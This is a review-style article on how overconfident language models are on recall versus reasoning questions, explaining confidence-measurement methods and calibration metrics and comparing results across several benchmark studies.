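# Overconfidence in language models on recall and reasoning questions

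## How confidence is measured, and what separates recall from reasoning

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People use these models to look up facts and solve problems, and a model can estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. The model is well calibrated if these estimates match its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its estimates exceed its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on questions ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect.

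*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. A model might answer "Kazuo Tanaka" and state 90% confidence. The same model might then add 4,787 and 2,968, drop a carry, and give 7,655 instead of 7,755, again with 90% confidence. It could have worked out the correct sum and checked it using only the numbers in the question, but to answer the award question it needed to have learned the name in training.

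Overconfidence in language models may be mainly a problem of recall, but this has to be tested by comparing how much models overstate their certainty when they must recall a fact and when they must work out an answer. Another question is how a model becomes confident of a fact it does not have.

### Recall questions and reasoning questions

A recall question asks for a stored fact that nobody could derive from the question itself, such as a person's birthplace. A reasoning question has an answer that can be worked out step by step from the information in the question and general rules. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes fairly pure examples of both. One question asks for the fifth word of a particular chapter in a Harry Potter novel, which a model can't work out by reasoning. Another asks for the third decimal digit of √867, multiplied by √456 and rounded,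 which depends almost entirely on reasoning.

Most test questions require both recall and reasoning. Two examples come from *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026). In one, 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 kelvin fill 49.2 litres, and the model must find the pressure. It has to recall the law PV = nRT and the value of the constant R, then substitute and divide, which gives about 1 atmosphere. In the other, the model must find the pH of a weak acid from its concentration C and its dissociation constant K<sub>a</sub>. It has to recall that pH = −log √(K<sub>a</sub>C) before it can do the arithmetic, which gives about 2.87. Both problems follow the same procedure (recall a formula, substitute, compute) but require entirely different facts. If a model gives the wrong pH at 90% confidence, it may have misremembered the formula or made a mistake taking the square root, and often the final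 answer alone is not enough to tell which.

Abdaljalil and colleagues built 144 such pairs to separate recall from reasoning. They compared reasoning configurations of several models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with standard configurations. In 63 of the 69 pairs where the reasoning configuration gained anything, it gained on only one of the two questions. They take this to mean that the extra work mostly helped models recall the right facts. That is probably too strong, because a real improvement in reasoning that shows up only on the harder question of a pair also counts as a gain in knowledge. They therefore treat their figure as an upper bound. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a multi-step question tests only reasoning.

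Standard tests also mix recall and reasoning. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by how much a model must transform information between question and answer, which they treat as a continuum. They then sort 24 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by what each mainly tests. They put GPQA, a set of graduate science questions by PhD-level experts, in the reasoning group, although they note that it needs substantial domain knowledge. They put SciQ, a set of science exam questions, in the knowledge group, although some of its items need inference. The knowledge group also includes QASC, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. In biomedicine, Abdaljalil and colleagues cite a classifier by Thapa and colleagues that labelled only 32.8% of test items as needing multi-step reasoning.

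Studies of overconfidence usually compare whole benchmarks, but "knowledge" and "reasoning" benchmarks both mix recall with reasoning. If overconfidence came mainly from recall, a reasoning benchmark full of domain facts would also show a good deal of it, and comparing the benchmarks would understate the difference between recall and reasoning.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to prompt the model to add a percentage to its answer, which is called its stated confidence. This works on any model, including commercial ones whose internals are closed to outsiders. But the model generates the percentage as it does any other text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that it may partly reflect the framing of the prompt or the model's training to follow instructions. With small models, the percentage can be nearly uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency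 into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Researchers can also ask a model to forecast whether it will answer a question correctly before it tries (pre-answer confidence), or to judge an answer it has already given (post-answer confidence). Only post-answer confidence can draw on information from the attempt.

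Researchers can also measure confidence without asking the model, by using token probabilities. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers can read off the probability it assigned to its own answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that such probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. They are harder to interpret for open-ended answers, because the probability is spread over different wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model could be quite certain that the answer is Washington and still assign a modest probability to each wording.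 Lettered options avoid this problem, which is one reason multiple-choice and open-ended questions can give different results for the same model.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and the chain usually contains the answer by the time they give it. The model then copies that answer with near certainty, so the token probabilities of the final answer can be high however poor the reasoning was, as *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by cutting the chain off at 90% of its length and requesting an answer there. Accuracy at the cut did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full chain, and the probabilities had not yet saturated.

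Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. Wei and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times, at a setting that lets the output vary, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The models' stated confidence was well above their accuracy, but for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the frequency of an answer roughly equalled its accuracy. The same model can therefore look overconfident or well calibrated on the same questions, depending on how confidence is measured.

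*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that measuring confidence by repeating a question takes a lot of computation. Repetition also doesn't expose a mistake that never varies. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for how output varies. The model answered some questions wrongly every time, without expressing doubt. If the wrong answer is also the same each time, agreement is 100% and the method assigns complete confidence to an error.

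Finally, a researcher can show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure as P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True". Because the model judges one definite answer, it no longer matters how its probability is spread over different wordings of that answer. The weakness is that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. Kadavath and colleagues got better judgements by first showing the model many of its own attempts at the question, so that it could compare the proposed answer with alternatives.

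### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Suppose a model gives *N* answers. Let *c<sub>i</sub>* be its confidence in answer *i*, and let *z<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{Overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, requires one more step. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, *n<sub>b</sub>*:

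$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

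If a model puts 90% confidence on five answers and 30% on another five, and three in each group are right, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its overconfidence is zero. But its confidence is 0.30 too high in the first group and 0.30 too low in the second, so ECE is 0.30. The Brier score is the mean squared error. At 90% confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 30%, it is 0.49 for a right answer and 0.09 for a wrong one. The ten errors add up to 3.30, so the score is 0.33. If the model had put 60% on every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated but would still have scored 0.24, because each answer is either right or wrong. For AUROC, the six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in six pairs, lower in six and the same in twelve. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.5.

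The table sets this case beside three others, each with six right answers out of ten.

| Confidence in the ten answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 30% on five; three right in each group | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90% on all ten | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 30% on all ten | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | +0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

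The first three rows have the same accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC. One model is heavily overconfident, one is heavily underconfident, and in the mixed case the two errors cancel. ECE cannot distinguish them because it takes the absolute value of each distance, which discards the sign, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately. An ECE of 0.30 implies only that overconfidence lies between −0.30 and +0.30. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and it falls to zero if all ten answers of the mixed case are put into a single bin.

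In the last row, the model is overconfident by 31 points but ranks its answers perfectly. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, while overconfidence depends only on their average level. Accepting the answers at 95% and discarding those at 85% would leave no errors. Real models show a weaker version of this pattern. Steyvers and Peters give the example of GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice test, where confidence exceeded accuracy but AUROC was still 0.778. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, rescales a model's confidence to fit its accuracy on a separate set of questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) explains that this can reduce ECE but does not change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order.

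Comparing scores across sets of questions can also mislead, because a change in accuracy can change the score even when confidence stays the same. A model that puts 90% on everything has an ECE of 0.10 where it gets 80% right and 0.50 where it gets 40% right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about comparisons between models in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Across 40 comparisons, they found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. The same arithmetic applies when one model faces two sets of questions, and it applies to overconfidence as much as to ECE. Accuracy and ECE do not always move together. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable relation between them across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, as one would expect of a model whose confidence falls when its accuracy does. But if a recall test is harder than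 a reasoning test, greater overconfidence on the recall test may be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than to recall.

### Wrong, confident and overconfident

Overconfidence is a property of a set of answers, so one or two errors cannot establish it. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and nine are right, its confidence matches its accuracy, even though one answer is wrong. The mistaken award winner and the mistaken sum, each given at 90%, could therefore both come from a perfectly calibrated model. A model that gives ten answers at 10% confidence and gets nine wrong is also calibrated on those answers, though it may be useless as a source of facts.

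Research on "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, often blurs these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 hallucination papers and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

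On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer 1.0%, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.6% wrongly and declined 75.3%. GPT-4o abstained far less often, but these rates do not show whether it is the more overconfident model, because the grading ignores how sure a model claims to be. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, a model that names the wrong footballer and adds that it is not totally sure gets the same mark as one that gives the same name without hedging.

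## What comparisons of recall and reasoning questions show

Several studies have tested the same models on both recall and reasoning questions, and their results conflict. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was worst calibrated on recall. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.324 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, 0.136 on competition mathematics and 0.081 on logic puzzles. In contrast, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) found that two newer models were best calibrated on recall. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.194 on trivia, 0.315 on mathematics and 0.286 on logic, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ECEs of 0.077, 0.108 and 0.472 on the same subjects.

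The studies differ in what they asked the models and when. Zeng and colleagues told each model to reason step by step, then give an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. Their mathematics problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, and their puzzles came from the reasoning part of LiveBench, where a model may have to work out who is lying. Their factual questions came from SimpleQA and from FreshQA, where some questions rest on a false premise.

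Kale had the model answer each question, then showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The recall questions were 750 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The reasoning questions were 500 problems that users had posted on Mathematics Stack Exchange (RealMath) and 400 puzzles that require deduction or spatial reasoning (RiddleBench).

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked three open models, before any attempt, how likely they were to answer a question correctly, then had each model answer it 100 times. Their Brier score compares the stated confidence with the share of those 100 answers that were right, while the ordinary Brier score compares it with one answer at a time. Their scores are therefore lower than ordinary ones. For example, a stated confidence of 70% on a question the model gets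 right 70 times in 100 scores zero, which is perfect, but would average 0.21 under the ordinary score.

Michael and colleagues published each model's accuracy and mean confidence on every question set, which shows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. The sets include SciQ (science trivia), BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

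The table gives each model's error on each set, with accuracy in brackets where published. Figures can be compared within a row, but not between studies that use different measures.

| Study and measure | Model | Recall questions | Reasoning questions | Largest error on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, ECE | Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleQA 0.625 (6%) | AIME 0.760 (11%), LiveBench 0.540 (38%) | AIME |
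| | DeepCoder-14B | SimpleQA 0.705 (5%) | AIME 0.222 (58%), LiveBench 0.222 (63%) | SimpleQA |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | SimpleQA 0.515 (21%) | AIME 0.570 (23%), LiveBench 0.389 (50%) | AIME |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | SimpleQA 0.324 (30%) | AIME 0.136 (68%), LiveBench 0.081 (89%) | SimpleQA |
| Kale, ECE after answering | GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA 0.194 | RealMath 0.315, RiddleBench 0.286 | RealMath |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA 0.077 | RealMath 0.108, RiddleBench 0.472 | RiddleBench |
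| Yang, Wu and colleagues, Brier score before answering | Olmo-3-7B | TriviaQA 0.272 (49%), SimpleQA 0.274 (2%) | GSM8K 0.044 (93%), AIME 0.213 (47%) | SimpleQA |
| | Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA 0.246 (60%), SimpleQA 0.467 (3%) | GSM8K 0.046 (94%), AIME 0.409 (21%) | SimpleQA |
| | gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA 0.120 (65%), SimpleQA 0.189 (4%) | GSM8K 0.025 (96%), AIME 0.058 (69%) | SimpleQA |
| Michael and colleagues, overconfidence in points | GPT-4o | SciQ −5 (97%), BoolQ +8 (85%) | LSAT +50 (36%) | LSAT |
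| | Llama-3.1-8B | SciQ +3 (91%), BoolQ +17 (69%) | LSAT +55 (34%) | LSAT |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | SciQ −4 (98%), BoolQ +11 (85%) | LSAT +4 (95%) | BoolQ |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SciQ −2 (98%), BoolQ +14 (85%) | LSAT +1 (97%) | BoolQ |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues, direction of error | Claude Opus 4.6 | Exact words: underconfident | Mathematics, spatial: underconfident | – |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Exact words: strongly overconfident | Spatial: strongly overconfident | – |

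### Training and prompts can reverse the order

DeepSeek-R1's result does not hold for ordinary chat models. Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model without special training in long reasoning, was worse calibrated on mathematics than on recall, with an ECE of 0.760 on AIME and 0.625 on SimpleQA.

Zeng and colleagues also tested two reasoning models of the same size from the same family. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training a Qwen model on long solutions written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepCoder-14B adds reinforcement learning on coding problems, which rewards the model for correct solutions. On AIME, ECE fell from 0.760 in the chat model to 0.342 in the distilled model and 0.222 in DeepCoder. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.625 to 0.719, then fell to 0.705. The 32-billion-parameter models behaved similarly on mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.240 and then 0.183. On SimpleQA, their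 ECE rose from 0.623 to 0.702, then fell to 0.624.

The models' ECE on mathematics fell mostly because their accuracy rose, so the drop does not show that the training taught them to judge their mathematics but not their memory. If nearly all of a model's calibration error is overconfidence, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives its mean confidence. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-14B was about 87% confident on AIME and got 11% right, while DeepCoder was about 80% confident and got 58% right. Confidence fell by seven points and accuracy rose by 46. On SimpleQA, DeepCoder was about 76% confident and got 5% right. It was almost as confident about facts as about mathematics, but its ECE was three times as high on facts because it answered far fewer of those questions correctly.

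DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence more. The same calculation gives about 82% on AIME and 62% on SimpleQA, a drop of 20 points, but the model's accuracy dropped by 38 points.

Changing the prompt can also reverse which type of question has the higher calibration error. When Zeng and colleagues had models answer first and evaluate their confidence in a second round, Qwen2.5-14B's ECE fell from 0.760 to 0.422 on AIME but only from 0.625 to 0.515 on SimpleQA, so recall became the worse of the two. The 32-billion-parameter version changed in the same way, to 0.289 on AIME and 0.506 on SimpleQA. The prompt had little effect on DeepSeek-R1's ECE on AIME but raised it from 0.324 to 0.551 on SimpleQA. The study's main evidence for a recall problem is that R1's ECE is higher on recall than on reasoning, and the size of that gap depends heavily on how the researchers asked for confidence.

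### Which way the errors run

When accuracy is very low, a high ECE can only mean overconfidence, even though ECE alone does not show direction. Confidence can't go below zero, so a model that gets 5% of its answers right can be underconfident by five points at most. DeepCoder's ECE of 0.705 on SimpleQA and Qwen2.5-14B's 0.760 on AIME must therefore be almost entirely overconfidence. The same reasoning applies to the Brier scores on SimpleQA. Qwen3-8B got 3% right and scored 0.467, which is what it would score by stating around 70% confidence on every question.

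When a model's accuracy is high, its ECE alone is not enough to show that it is overconfident. DeepSeek-R1 got 89% of the LiveBench puzzles right, and its ECE of 0.081 there could come from too much confidence or too little.

Kale does not report accuracy for the three English sets, which makes it harder to tell from the scores whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. He attributes Claude Sonnet 4.6's result on logic to "false certainty" after reasoning, which means overconfidence. If the whole ECE of 0.472 is overconfidence, Claude can't have solved more than 53% of the puzzles, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The puzzles must then have been hard for it, at least under the test's conditions, which included a limit of 450 tokens on each output, a little over 300 words. That is plenty for a trivia answer but tight for a puzzle with many constraints, so some of the wrong answers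 may have been unfinished.

Kale's two models also differ in how strong the evidence is that reasoning scores are worse than trivia scores. For GPT-5.4, the margin of error around the trivia score (0.194 ± 0.021) does not overlap with that of either reasoning score (0.315 ± 0.045 and 0.286 ± 0.041). For Claude, only the logic score is clearly worse than the trivia score (0.077 ± 0.024), because the mathematics score (0.108 ± 0.064) is too close to distinguish from it.

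The figures from Michael and colleagues do show whether models were overconfident or underconfident. On SciQ, ten of the eleven models were underconfident, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, by 15 points. On the LSAT questions, seven models were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. BoolQ also consists of trivia, but ten of the eleven models were overconfident on it, mostly by 8 to 17 points, which weakens the strong support that the other two results seem to give Kale.

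In this study, whether recall or reasoning produced more overconfidence depended on whether the model could solve the LSAT logic questions. The seven models that got fewer than half of them right were all more overconfident on the LSAT than on BoolQ trivia. The other four, DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, got between 95% and 97% right and were less overconfident on the LSAT than on BoolQ. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 14 points on BoolQ and by one point on the LSAT. The model o3 was underconfident on both, by three points on BoolQ and 15 on the LSAT.

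There are two reasons to be careful with the LSAT figures. Michael and colleagues told the models to keep their reasoning under 100 words, which probably hurt the models that needed to work through the possibilities in writing. They also kept only the 86 of 230 questions for which every model gave a usable response.

Answers to the reading questions from the SAT, an American college-admission test, depend on a passage in the prompt, so a model needs inference more than stored facts. The models got 94% right on average, and ten of the eleven were underconfident, more so than on SciQ. The average gap was −12 points on the SAT questions and −5 on SciQ. Underconfidence therefore appeared on both recall and reasoning questions, in the two sets that the models found easy.

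### Easy and hard sets of both kinds

The comparison between TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, favours the recall hypothesis most. All three models that Yang, Wu and colleagues tested scored far better on GSM8K. Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.044 there and 0.272 on TriviaQA, where lower is better. But the three models answered 93% to 96% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 49% to 65% on TriviaQA. A model that is nearly always right can score well by stating high confidence every time, even if it cannot tell which questions it will miss.

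It is possible to work out how much of the difference comes from this. Imagine a forecaster who knows only a model's average accuracy on a set and gives that number for every question. Under the scoring in this study, the forecaster's Brier score equals σ², the variance of the model's accuracy from question to question. Yang, Wu and colleagues don't list σ², but they do give the expected score of a forecaster who picks confidence figures at random between 0 and 1:

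$$\text{random score} = \frac{1}{3} - \bar{\mu} + \bar{\mu}^2 + \sigma^2$$

Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the model's average accuracy on the set, which they also publish, so σ² follows by subtraction. The results are:

| Model | Set | Forecast of average accuracy (σ²) | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | TriviaQA | 0.191 | 0.272 |
| | GSM8K | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.192 | 0.246 |
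| | GSM8K | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.158 | 0.120 |
| | GSM8K | 0.027 | 0.025 |

On GSM8K, no model did much better or worse than a forecaster who ignored the questions. The low scores there are evidence of high accuracy, but not much evidence about whether the models knew which problems they could solve. On TriviaQA, Olmo and Qwen3-8B did clearly worse than this forecaster, while gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, beat it by more than it had on GSM8K. After allowing for accuracy, Olmo and Qwen3-8B still show some sign of a recall problem, but gpt-oss-20b no longer does.

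One of those two models, Qwen3-8B, also loses its advantage on reasoning questions when the mathematics is harder. Yang, Wu and colleagues ran it with its reasoning mode off, and it got 21% of AIME answers right and scored 0.409. That is worse than its TriviaQA score and worse than the 0.280 it would have got by stating random numbers. It did worse still on SimpleQA, scoring 0.467 against 0.311 for random numbers.

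ECE varies just as much among recall sets. Kale had three native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, write 201 questions about local events and public information from Marathi news outlets. GPT-5.4's post-answer ECE on them was 0.287, almost exactly its ECE on logic puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.255, more than three times its ECE on TriviaQA. The language explains little of this, since translating TriviaQA into Marathi left GPT-5.4's ECE almost unchanged and raised Claude's by only 0.045. Kale cautions that the local questions also differ from the translated ones in other ways, so the gap may not be due to local knowledge alone. Still, had he used these questions instead of TriviaQA to test recall, GPT-5.4 would have shown no clear difference between recall and reasoning.

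For Confidence Bench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 50 questions in each of four categories to try to isolate different sources of error. Two categories are exact-word recall and precise mathematics, as in the Harry Potter and square-root questions. Spatial questions require the model to follow objects through a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom. "Unknowable" questions require access to a particular object or event, for example to know the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day.

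Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, with an overall accuracy of 76% and an ECE of 0.069. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose overall ECE was 0.344, was severely overconfident on both exact words, a recall category, and spatial questions, a reasoning category. Neither model, then, was miscalibrated on only one type of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics, which is some evidence that models are better calibrated on reasoning, but the spatial results show that this does not hold for every reasoning task.

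The most surprising results came from the unknowable questions, which ask for facts that no model could be expected to have. The models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing right among four options, and were right more often than that. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident. Models can evidently recognise that some facts are out of their reach, so lacking a fact is not enough to make a model confident of it. The high confidence on SimpleQA must involve something that the Madrid kiosk question lacks.

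OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused many of the exact-word questions, mostly because they would not reproduce copyrighted text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so this rule adds perfectly calibrated answers to the recall category of any model that refuses. The Claude models and the Gemini 3.1 models hardly ever refused, and the rule makes little difference to the results for Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite.

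### Telling right answers from wrong ones

AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks its answers, gives somewhat different results that are less favourable to recall. All eight models that Zeng and colleagues tested had a lower AUROC on SimpleQA than on AIME. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 0.705 on SimpleQA and 0.942 on AIME. DeepCoder had a much higher AUROC than Qwen2.5-14B on AIME (0.873 compared with 0.670) but only a slightly higher one on SimpleQA (0.632 compared with 0.622).

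The estimates of mean confidence suggest that DeepCoder's ECE on mathematics fell mostly because it solved more problems. The rise in AUROC shows that its confidence also became better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, though there was almost no such improvement on factual questions.

Kale's results for GPT-5.4 fit this pattern. Its post-answer AUROC was 0.606 on trivia, 0.690 on logic and 0.751 on mathematics. Its confidence was therefore least useful for spotting errors on trivia, where its ECE was lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits less well. Its AUROC was 0.791 on mathematics, but the difference between trivia (0.703) and logic (0.695) was well within the margin of error.

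The evidence that models are especially weak on recall is thus stronger for ranking than for overconfidence, but it is not conclusive. Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.489 on LiveBench, slightly worse than chance and well below its 0.622 on SimpleQA. AUROC also depends on how varied the questions are. If a set mixes very easy problems with impossible ones, a model can separate many of its right and wrong answers just by giving lower confidence on problems that look hard. SimpleQA was designed to be difficult for models, so it may offer fewer such clues.

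In Kale, two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers into knowledge gaps, fabricated knowledge and failures of reasoning. Fabrications carried the highest confidence, with a post-answer average of 76%, and failures of reasoning the lowest. Part of this gap comes from how the categories were defined, so it is not clear evidence that models are surer of invented facts than of bad reasoning. An answer counted as a fabrication if the model *confidently* produced a false fact, entity or use of a theorem, and as a knowledge gap if the model lacked the information or openly hedged. These definitions tend to put confident errors in the fabrication category. The category also includes misused theorems, which are errors of recall inside mathematical problems, so it does not correspond to the factual question sets.

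### Comparisons at similar accuracy

Tests of confidence have included newer models than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but each test covers only one kind of question. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so they somewhat distinguished the conjectures it could settle from those it could not, but the study has no recall questions for comparison. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes Claude Sonnet 5 but covers only factual questions. It kept just 99 short-answer questions per model and notes its limited statistical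 power.

In a few of the older comparisons, a model was about equally accurate on recall and reasoning. These cases are more informative than the raw contrasts because a difference in average accuracy can't explain a difference in calibration error. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, got 23% of the AIME problems right and between 21% and 24% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. Its ECE was 0.570 on AIME and 0.515 on SimpleQA. At this accuracy, both errors are mostly overconfidence, and the error was slightly larger on mathematics. The difference is small given that the mathematics test had only 60 problems, even though Zeng and colleagues ran it five times.

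The Brier scores from Yang, Wu and colleagues suggest the opposite, since two models had lower (better) scores on AIME than on TriviaQA. Olmo-3-7B scored 0.272 on TriviaQA and 0.213 on AIME, with accuracy of 49% and 47%. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.120 and 0.058, with accuracy of 65% and 69%. Part of each difference arises because accuracy varied more from question to question on TriviaQA, but part remains after allowing for that. Compared with a forecaster who always gives the average accuracy, Olmo was worse by 0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on AIME, while gpt-oss-20b was better by 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.06 on AIME.

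In these matched cases, DeepSeek-V3 stated its confidence after working through the problem, and the other two models stated theirs before trying. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that calibration improves more after an attempt on logic and mathematics than on factual recall, so the timing should have favoured reasoning in DeepSeek-V3's case. Yet DeepSeek-V3 was the model that did worse on mathematics. With three models and only 60 or 90 AIME problems in each study, the conflict may be noise, or it may reflect differences in how the developers trained the models.

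Together, the comparisons show that neither recall nor reasoning always produces more overconfidence than the other. They can't show whether recall adds to overconfidence when questions are equally difficult, because difficulty varies widely even among recall sets. The lowest and highest accuracies in the table, 2% on SimpleQA and 98% on SciQ, are both from recall sets.

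## How difficulty changes the gap between confidence and accuracy

Psychologists found that difficulty affects the gap between people's confidence and accuracy long before anyone tested language models. In a typical experiment, a person chooses between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants, and states a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100% (certainty). *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) credits a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff with drawing attention to the hard-easy effect. People were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they did better. The same pattern in a language model could make it look more overconfident on recall than on reasoning just because the recall test was harder.

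### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

The effect appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Let *a* be accuracy on a set of questions and *c* mean confidence, so that overconfidence is *c* − *a*. Across many sets, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,\,c-a)=\operatorname{Cov}(a,c)-\operatorname{Var}(a)$$

A negative value indicates the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises. The value is negative unless confidence rises, on average, by at least one point for every point of accuracy. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) derives the mathematical conditions for the effect and concludes that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. Finding it in a language model is therefore weak evidence of any special fault, and the size of the effect is more informative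 than its presence.

Random error is one reason confidence might change too little. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, examined an apparent contradiction between two lines of research, one generally finding underconfidence and the other overconfidence. They showed that random error in reporting could produce both patterns even when a judge's private judgements were perfectly calibrated.

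Suppose a judge knows its true chance of being right on each question, but its reported confidence is ten points too high or ten points too low, with equal chance, and cannot leave the scale from 50% to 100%. On the hardest questions, where the judge is purely guessing, half the reports are 60% and the other half stay at 50%, so confidence averages 55% and the judge looks overconfident by five points. On questions with a true chance of 75%, the errors cancel. On the easiest questions, which the judge always gets right, confidence averages 95% and the judge looks underconfident by five points.

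### How much of the effect is an artefact

Juslin and colleagues call this a scale-end effect, and they argue that psychologists had mistaken it, along with other statistical artefacts, for a bias in how people think. Another artefact arises because accuracy is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. In their example, a judge has 75% confidence and 75% true accuracy on each of four sets of questions, but luck in the choice of questions makes the observed accuracy 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The judge then appears underconfident by five points on the "easy" sets and overconfident by five on the "hard" ones. The correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1, even though difficulty has no real effect on overconfidence.

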